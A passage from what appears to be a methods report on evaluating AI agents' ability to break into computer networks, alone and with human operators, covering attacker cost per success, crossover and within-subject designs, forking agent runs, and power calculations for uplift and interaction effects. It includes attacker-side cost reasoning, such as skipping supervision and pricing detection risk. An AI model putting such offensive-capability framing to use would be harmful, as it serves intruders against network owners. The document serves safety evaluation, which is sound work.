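| Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | $168 median | One successful run | Any cost of being detected |
| *CAI* | $109, against $17,218 for people | Model usage, against wages of €45 an hour | People's time when they helped the agent |
| Lin and colleagues, some versions of ARTEMIS | $18 an hour, against $60 for professionals | An hour of work, whatever it finds | The staff who watched the agents |

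The wages of people who supervise or help an agent can make it more expensive than a human professional. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a member of the research team watched the agents at all times for safety. If that person had earned the professionals' $60 an hour and watched one agent, supervised ARTEMIS would have cost $78 an hour, more than a professional working alone. An attacker who doesn't care about damage could skip the supervision. In RAND's re-test, half an hour of human help at the same wage would have more than doubled the total cost.

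Three "very easy" challenges account for about $11,000, or 64%, of the human cost in the *CAI* comparison. The recorded human times are nearly five days for one and more than two days for each of the others, while the agent solved each in a minute or less. The human times run until the first person solved the challenge, and they probably include long periods when nobody was working on it. Without these three challenges, the ratio of human to agent cost falls from more than 150 to below 60. On the hardest challenges, the ratio was about 10, and the agent took longer than people.

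*CAI* also uses the best combination of model and agent design for each challenge. An attacker who didn't know in advance which would work would have to pay for failed combinations too. Tang and colleagues handle failures better. They include the cost of unsolved challenges and count the full time budget for each when they report that the best agent needed about a fifth of the human runtime. (Their paper gives the agent's cost as $96.32 in one place and $95.32 in another. Its category averages support the lower figure.)

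Setup costs matter most to attackers with few targets. Suppose an expert costs $500 per success, while an agent costs $67 per success after a one-time setup of $5,000 (invented figures). The agent becomes cheaper overall only from the twelfth success. Setup can also be free if someone else has already done the work, as when one model in RAND's re-test built on another's progress. The comparison also depends on model prices. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models matched older closed ones on some tests and were much cheaper to run.

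None of the costs in the table includes a penalty for detection. If each failed attempt costs an attacker L, for instance in lost infrastructure, the cost per success becomes

(c + (1 − p)L)/p

where c is the cost of the attempt itself. In the earlier example, the agent alone and the supervised agent both cost $300 per success when L is $100. Above that, the operator makes successes cheaper.

If one failure alerts the defenders and rules out another attempt on the same target, the right measure is the expected gain from a single attempt, not cost per success. For a target worth V, the expected gain is 0.30V − $20 with the agent alone and 0.80V − $220 with the operator, so the operator is worth paying for when the target is worth more than $400.

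## Assigning people, targets and runs to conditions

A human-AI team can look faster, cheaper or more successful than people working alone only because it had more skilled people or easier targets. Random assignment prevents this on average, but in a trial with a few dozen people, most of the skilled ones can still end up in the same condition. This risk remains in a **between-subject design**, where each person works in only one condition. In a **within-subject design**, each person works both alone and with the agent, and researchers compare that person's results across the two conditions.

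### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose n people work in each condition, scores in both conditions have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between a person's score alone and the same person's score with the agent. The variance of the estimated uplift is then

Between-subject: 2σ²/n

Within-subject: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The within-subject trial also needs only n people instead of 2n, because each one works twice.

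It gains more precision if the people who do best alone also do best with the agent. Riedl and Weidmann estimated a correlation of only 0.34 between the two abilities in their question-answering data. If scores in an intrusion trial had that correlation, the variance would fall by about a third. The correlation between scores from single attempts would probably be lower, since luck affects each attempt.

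Dropouts also distort the comparison less in a within-subject trial, where everyone works in both conditions, because a no-show is missing from both. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) instead split 29 volunteers into separate groups, 14 with AI and 15 without. Four people never turned up, all of them in the AI group. Chance alone would put all four in that group about 4% of the time.

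The main drawback is that nobody can attack the same network twice as a newcomer, so researchers need a second network of similar difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann's data include a group who answered each question alone and then again with AI. The equivalent for intrusions would be to give people the agent after they had explored the network. That would measure how well the agent helps someone who is stuck, which isn't the same as uplift.

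People may also learn from watching the agent, for example by discovering a tool that they later use when working alone. This is **carryover**, an effect of one condition that lasts into the next. It raises later human-alone scores, which makes the uplift look smaller.

Having everyone work without AI first avoids this carryover, but then the AI condition always comes after practice. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes such a trial, in which 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI and then an hour on a different one with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was significant. The paper warns that participants may have applied what they learned in the first hour, which would make the AI seem more helpful than it was. Some may also have been short of time in the second hour, which would make it seem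 less helpful. Since everyone followed the same order, the data can't separate these effects from the model's.

### A crossover with four networks

In a crossover, different groups go through the conditions in different orders. The simplest version has two sessions. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) had 20 people program with and without an AI assistant, half of them in each order, with different tasks in each session. Using both orders balances the effects of practice and fatigue across the conditions, but two sessions aren't enough to distinguish carryover from a difference in skill between the two groups.

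A longer crossover can do so. In the plan below, four equal groups attack four networks, W to Z, over four days. The networks form a Latin square, a grid in which each network appears once in every row and once in every column.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, alone | X, with agent | Y, with agent | Z, alone |
| 2 | Y, with agent | Z, alone | W, alone | X, with agent |
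| 3 | X, alone | Y, alone | Z, with agent | W, with agent |
| 4 | Z, with agent | W, with agent | X, alone | Y, alone |

Everyone works alone twice and with the agent twice. On each day and on each network, two groups work alone and two work with the agent. Differences in skill, network difficulty, and day-to-day practice or fatigue therefore cancel out of the average uplift, provided that each simply adds to or subtracts from the score.

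The order of conditions also balances carryover from the day before. From day 2 onward, each condition follows a day of working alone three times and a day of working with the agent three times, counted across the groups. Researchers can therefore estimate the previous day's effect separately from the uplift.

The plan doesn't correct for lasting skills that people learn from using the agent. Five of the eight human-alone cells come after the group has already used it. If using the agent once permanently raised a person's solo success rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would understate the uplift by about 6 points. Researchers can check for this by analyzing day 1 as a separate between-subject trial, since nobody has used the agent before then. The plan also gives imprecise estimates of the uplift on individual networks, because these come from comparing different people. For example,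 groups 1 and 2 attack W alone, while groups 3 and 4 attack it with the agent.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar crossover, planned for 60 freelance developers who will repair vulnerable programs. Two groups alternate between working manually and with AI over four tasks, so that each task is done both ways. Each task needs a different kind of fix, which limits how much solving one can help with the next. But if participants take the tasks in the listed order, each task after the first follows one done in the other condition, so the design can't separate the AI's effect from carryover between consecutive tasks.

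### Matched pairs and a solo first day

Matched pairs are a compromise between the two designs. Researchers pair people with similar experience, as Yu and colleagues did, and randomly give one member of each pair the agent. The within-subject variance formula still applies, with n as the number of pairs and ρ as the correlation between partners' scores. People with similar experience can still differ in skill, so pairing usually improves precision less than comparing people with themselves does. However, pairing avoids carryover and lets both partners attack the same network, so it suits researchers who can build only one large network.

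Another compromise is to measure skill directly by having everyone work alone in the first round, as in Riedl and Weidmann's data. A randomly chosen group also worked alone in the second round before getting AI. They did slightly worse in that round than in the first, which suggests fatigue, so always putting the AI last slightly understated its benefit.

An intrusion trial could have everyone attack a small network alone on the first day, then randomly assign them to work alone or with the agent on the second. Researchers could use the first day's results to adjust for skill, and nobody would work alone after seeing the agent. This design is probably better than the four-day crossover when the participants are novices, because they have the most to learn from watching the agent.

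### The agent-alone condition has no participants

The agent-alone condition isn't in the Latin square because it has no people to rotate. An agent that starts with a fresh conversation on a reset network remembers nothing of its previous run, so evaluators can run it on every target as often as the budget allows. Riedl and Weidmann used 50 solo runs per question for each model, whereas about 5 people answered each question alone and 15 with AI. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models on ten practice machines, with ten attempts at each. None fully compromised a machine, although they completed 41 to 54% of the intermediate steps on average. (The models received descriptions of the vulnerabilities and of the steps to complete, so these attempts weren't free of human help.)

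Extra runs of one model are not equivalent to extra people. A hundred runs give a precise success rate for that model with that setup, but they don't show how another model would do. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) plan to address a similar problem in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, a study where people and agents jointly land a simulated spacecraft. They will train ten copies of each of four types of agent and pair each copy with ten people, so that one lucky training run isn't mistaken for a strength of the whole type. Evaluators who test a single language model should spread the solo runs over the whole trial, in case the developer updates the model partway through.

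A crossover also helps less with the operator's increment, because the agent-only condition has no participants. The uplift compares each person's results with and without the agent, which cancels much of the variation in skill. The increment compares people who have the agent with the agent alone, so that variation remains. Even with unlimited agent-only runs, the estimate of the increment can't be more precise than the estimate of the team's success rate.

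### A model with random people and targets

A mixed-effects model can analyse all three conditions together. For person i and target j, one version is

Human alone: log odds of success = aH + ui − dj

Team: log odds of success = aHA + vi − ej

Agent alone: log odds of success = aA − fj

Each a is the average level for that condition. Person i's skill is ui when working alone and vi when working with the agent, and target j's difficulty in the three conditions is dj, ej and fj. The agent-alone line has no term for a person. In a crossover, the first two lines also need terms for the day and the previous day's condition.

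The effects of people and targets are **random effects**, meaning that the model treats them as draws from wider populations and estimates how much those populations vary. It also estimates how strongly people's skill when working alone correlates with their skill at directing the agent, and whether the same targets are hard in every condition. All the solo runs on one target share the same fj, so a hundred runs on one network don't count as evidence about a hundred networks.

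To get the uplift or the interaction contrast in percentage points, the analyst simulates many people and targets from the fitted model, averages their predicted success rates in each condition, and subtracts. Using a single typical person on a typical target would give a different answer, because probability is not a linear function of log odds.

| Comparison | Does individual skill cancel? | What the result generalizes to |
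|---|---|---|
| AI uplift | Partly, if people work in both conditions | People and targets like those sampled, with this agent |
| Operator's increment | No | People and targets like those sampled, with this agent |
| Agent alone against the empty condition | No people are involved | Targets like those sampled, with this agent |

Generalizing to other targets is often the weakest part of such a study. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment in which people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone on 20 logic questions. When they treated those questions as a sample of all such questions, the advantage over the better of the two was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so it might have disappeared with different questions. The advantage held up on two other tasks with 50 questions each. Four networks are far too few to show how much networks vary, so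 researchers who use the crossover above should present its results as findings about those four.

The type of team also limits how far results generalize. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers and found five distinct types of team under the same name, which led them to question whether findings carry over from one type to another. They classified teams partly by whether a team forms for a single task or lasts. Results from a trial in which people work with an agent for a few days may poorly predict the performance of testers who have worked with one for a year.

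### Forking a run at an intervention

Assigning runs to conditions can show what operators add overall, but not which of their interventions mattered. Yu and colleagues recorded whether the agent changed direction after each intervention, but they had no copy of the run that continued without the intervention, so they could not tell what the agent would have done otherwise.

**Forking** provides that copy. When the operator intervenes, the evaluator saves the state of the network, the agent's conversation and its files. Several copies then continue with the operator's message and several without it, and nobody steers any of them. If 12 of 20 copies break in with the message and 5 of 20 without it (invented figures), the message raised the chance of success from that saved state by about 35 percentage points.

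The evaluator has to decide what happens in the run without the operator's input. If the operator interrupted unprompted, the agent carries on. If the agent had asked a question, it may need a standard reply, such as an instruction to use its own judgment. Unprompted interruptions are especially worth forking because they more often restrict or stop the agent's work. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 39% of them did so, compared with 7% of operators' replies.

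A single fork doesn't measure the value of having an operator throughout. Suppose an agent always fails alone but always succeeds when an operator gives it three hints. If the agent needs all three, a fork at the second hint shows no effect, because the copies never receive the third. If any one hint is enough, the same fork also shows no effect, because the copies already have the first.

In principle, forking a random sample of team runs at every intervention would measure effects that add up to the operator's increment. This is because each intervention changes the agent's chance of succeeding alone from that point on, and that chance doesn't change on average between interventions. But the forks would have to capture everything the operator did, including time spent thinking while the agent waited. Running the agent alone from the start takes far fewer resources.

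Leaving the operator in charge after the fork would be more realistic, but an operator who has seen one copy succeed can't direct the other as if they hadn't. A new operator could take over but would lack the first operator's experience of the earlier hours. The evaluator also can't replay the first operator's later messages in both copies, since some would answer questions that appear in only one copy.

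Other actions leave effects that restoring the network can't reverse. If the operator let the agent test an outside system, that system may have locked an account or otherwise changed. A human defender who noticed the attack will remember it. Forks therefore work best on ranges with no live defenders and no outside connections.

An operator's decision to stop is one of the easiest actions to undo. With a saved copy of the network and the conversation, an evaluator could resume the test that A13 abandoned in the trial by Yu and colleagues, tell the agent to keep looking, and see how often it broke in.

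## How many participants and runs are needed

The interaction contrast combines the measurement errors of all four success rates. A trial large enough to measure AI uplift may therefore be far too small to show whether the operator and the agent achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

### The standard error of the interaction contrast

With n independent attempts, the estimate of a success rate p has variance p(1 − p)/n. The contrast adds two rates and subtracts two, but the variances of independent estimates always add:

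SE = √[pHA(1 − pHA)/nHA + pH(1 − pH)/nH + pA(1 − pA)/nA + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

The **power** of a trial is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. With n attempts in every condition, this requires

n = 7.85 × (sum of the four p(1 − p) terms) / contrast²

Suppose people alone succeed in 15% of attempts, the agent alone in 30% and the team in 65%. These rates are invented. Suppose also that the empty condition is an idle machine, so p0 is exactly zero. The contrast is then 0.65 − 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.20. The variance terms are 0.2275, 0.1275 and 0.21, which sum to 0.565, so n is 7.85 × 0.565/0.04, or about 111.

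| Quantity | True value | Attempts per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AI uplift | 0.50 | About 11 |
| Operator's increment | 0.35 | About 28 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.20 | About 111 |

The last row requires 222 people, if each makes one attempt, and 111 agent runs. Since agent runs need no participants, an evaluator can add more of them until their error is negligible. This lowers the total from 0.565 to 0.355, the part contributed by the two human conditions, so about 70 people in each are enough. With 80 people in each, about 320 agent runs would be enough.

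These formulas are approximations that work poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. In those cases, the evaluator should simulate the trial many times and count how often it detects the effect.

### The 16-times rule

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for planning such trials. In a balanced design, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times the sample. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which multiplies the required sample by four again.

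The invented example fits the rule. The agent adds 0.50 with an operator and 0.30 without one, so its main effect is the average, 0.40, which is twice the interaction. About seven attempts per condition would be enough to detect the main effect, a sixteenth of the 111 needed for the interaction. AI uplift includes only the attempts with an operator, so it is not a main effect. In this example, detecting the interaction takes about ten times the sample needed to detect the uplift.

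The factor of 16 depends heavily on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman's follow-up post (2023) explains. If the agent adds 10 percentage points without an operator and 30 with one, the main effect and the interaction are both 20 points, and the factor falls to four. If the agent adds nothing alone and 40 points with an operator, estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the main effect. Identifying an agent that is useless without an operator therefore takes much less data than identifying one that an operator moderately improves.

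The same arithmetic applies to operator expertise. If a trial needs 100 novices to measure uplift, it would need about 800 participants to show that experts gain 70% less, based on a general calculation from the research-methods blog Data Colada.

### What existing trials could detect

The table gives the smallest true difference that each of two trials had an 80% chance of detecting. The figure for Yu and colleagues, who had 20 people in each arm, uses the observed rates of internal access and does not account for the matching of pairs. The figure for Aguirre and colleagues assumes, as before, four equal groups and a completion rate of about 30% on the easiest attack chain.

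| Trial | Comparison | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | AI uplift | 37 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Uplift of the 26 most experienced people against that of the other 14 | 78 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | AI uplift, both skill tiers together | 20 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | AI uplift within one tier | 29 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Uplift of novices against that of technical participants | 41 points |

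Twenty people per arm were enough to detect the 50-point uplift in internal access, which has a 95% interval from about 24 to 76 points, but too few to detect the interaction between operator and agent reliably. Even if Yu and colleagues had run the agent alone often enough to know its solo rate exactly, a true interaction of 0.20, as in the example, would have had only a 32% chance of reaching significance. They ran it alone only once, so its solo rate could be anywhere from zero to 95% and the interaction anywhere from +0.50 to −0.45, before allowing for error in the two human conditions.

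The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had no agent-alone condition, so the interaction it measured was between AI access and skill. It had roughly a 14% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, the gap it observed between the tiers. It would have needed about 1,560 people for an 80% chance. Almost everyone failed on the harder chains, where the difference between people with and without AI in a tier would have been significant only if about six of the 39 with AI had succeeded and none of those without it had.

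A trial planned around the effect found in the last one can easily be too small. If the true rates are those in the invented example, a trial with 12 people per condition would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the interaction, even with unlimited agent runs, although the +0.50 contrast from Yu and colleagues suggests that 12 would be plenty. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn against planning this way because small studies with interesting results usually overestimate the effect.

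### Why more runs on a few targets stop helping

So far, the calculations treat every attempt as a separate piece of evidence. But attempts on the same network share its quirks, and repeating them doesn't show how other networks would differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With m targets and K runs on each, the variance of an average success rate is

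τ²/m + s²/(mK)

where τ² is the variance of the true rate from target to target and s² is the average variance from run to run on one target. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, targets are spread evenly from impossible to certain, so τ² is 1/12 and s² is 1/6.

| Targets | Runs per target | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.158 |
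| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.146 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.079 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.050 |

With four targets, the standard error cannot fall below 0.144 however many runs are added, so 40 runs on 40 targets are much more informative than 400 runs on four.

The interaction contrast has a similar limit. If it varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), detecting an average of 0.20 with 80% power takes at least 13 networks, regardless of how many people and runs each network has.

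Repeat runs are less useful when an agent performs consistently. In a test from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a model attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. Only about 7% of the variance in those results comes from differences between runs, so the repeats added little. Repeats are more useful for agents like Erdem's older models, whose results on a single target varied widely.

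Miller advises against making runs more consistent by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller's reason is that lowering it changes the model's behavior and can turn variation between runs into variation between targets, which repeating runs can't reduce.

If the evaluator cares only about the targets in the test, the τ² term drops out and the limit disappears. More runs then always help, though slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on a fixed set of 500 tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a gain of one point took about 36. A company testing its own network can use this approach, but a regulator estimating what an agent could do to companies in general needs to test more networks.

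### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

When a small trial finds a significant interaction, the estimate is probably too large. In the invented example, the true interaction is 0.20. With 20 attempts in each condition, the standard error is 0.168, so an estimate has to exceed 0.33 to be significant. Any significant positive estimate would therefore be at least 65% too large.

Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as evidence that the pair interferes when its interaction is positive. The table shows how often each error happens with the solo rates fixed at 15% and 30%.

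| True interaction | Attempts per condition | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 111 | 80% | 1.1 times | Almost never |
| 0.20 | 50 | 47% | 1.5 times | About 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 22% | 2.1 times | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6% | 8 times | 20% |

Journals and news reports make the problem worse if they favor significant results, because readers then see mostly the exaggerated ones.

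Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. In the invented example, showing that the interaction exceeds 0.05, rather than just zero, would take about 200 attempts per condition. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman himself considers the calculations mainly rhetorical and wouldn't typically use them in practice. For intrusion trials, the error rates are at least a useful warning against taking a large interaction estimate from 20 people at face value.

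### Ways to get more from a small trial

Most attempts at a hard intrusion fail, and a partial-progress score distinguishes an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that never started. Success was also rare in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without, and the ratio of the two rates had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. When the researchers tracked the steps within each task, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of 22. But that group was not ahead on the main outcome, and a high partial score doesn't guarantee success, as the agent's solo run in the trial by Yu and colleagues showed.

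A within-subject comparison needs fewer people. If people's results alone and with the agent correlated at 0.2, the invented example would need about 57 people instead of 140, assuming unlimited agent runs. But the design requires a second network and risks carryover.

Unequal allocation, with more attempts in the cheaper conditions, is the easiest remedy to adopt. However, the extra agent runs in the example reduce the number of participants needed by at most about 80, and they don't make the results apply to other targets.

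Bayesian shrinkage reduces the exaggeration by pulling a noisy estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. Suppose a trial with 20 attempts per condition estimates an interaction of 0.33, and the evaluator's prior expectation is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. The combined estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.37. With a prior standard deviation of 0.30, it would be 0.25. In a trial this small, the estimate depends about as much on the prior as on the data, so the evaluator should choose a prior in advance and also report results under several others. Hong and colleagues used a related model to share information between tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

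Pooling small trials can provide enough data. In the example, six trials with 20 attempts in each condition would be enough if they all measured the same interaction. That is unlikely at present. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that policymakers can't combine studies with different definitions, outcome measures and analyses. Models also change too quickly for pooling to work well. For example, an average of the results from the RAND trial and the re-test by Sperisen and colleagues wouldn't describe any model that people use. Trials without an agent-alone condition can't contribute to an estimate of the interaction.

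Finally, evaluators can report an interval instead of "significant" or "not significant". This requires no extra attempts and shows readers how uncertain the result is, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and someone still has to decide whether to release the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, similarly asks uplift studies to state clearly what their sample was and wasn't large enough to show. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper also favors estimates with intervals, but sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement in the example from 111 attempts per condition to about 190.

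### Why a non-significant interaction doesn't show additivity

Suppose a trial with 20 attempts per condition estimates an interaction of 0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.39. The result is not significant, but that doesn't show that the operator's and the agent's effects simply add up. The trial was too small to rule out either strong interference or an interaction nearly twice as large as the one in the example, since the interval includes both.

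Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on one laboratory task depended on participants' earlier experience with biology or with language models, and found no significant interaction. But comparing two equal halves of their sample would reliably detect only differences in uplift of about 44 percentage points or more, so the study could have missed large differences.

The opposite mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. If novices gain 25 points and experts 15, each with a standard error of 10, only the novices' gain is significant. But the difference between the two gains is 10 points with a standard error of 14, which is not significant. Data Colada lists this fallacy as one reason so many studies report interactions they were too small to detect.

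An **equivalence test** can provide evidence for additivity. Before the trial, the evaluator chooses a margin within which an interaction would be too small to affect the decision, such as ±10 percentage points. With that margin, the trial supports additivity on the additive scale, to within 10 points, only if the whole 90% interval for the contrast lies between −0.10 and +0.10. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level that rule out contrasts at or below −0.10 and at or above +0.10, respectively.

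If the true contrast is zero and the solo rates are still 15% and 30%, the test needs about 500 attempts per condition for an 80% chance of passing, or about 320 people in each human condition if agent runs are unlimited. A margin of 20 points reduces the 500 attempts to about 125, but the interaction in the example would then count as borderline negligible. With 20 attempts per condition, the 90% interval extends about 28 points either side of the estimate, so the trial could not pass at either margin.
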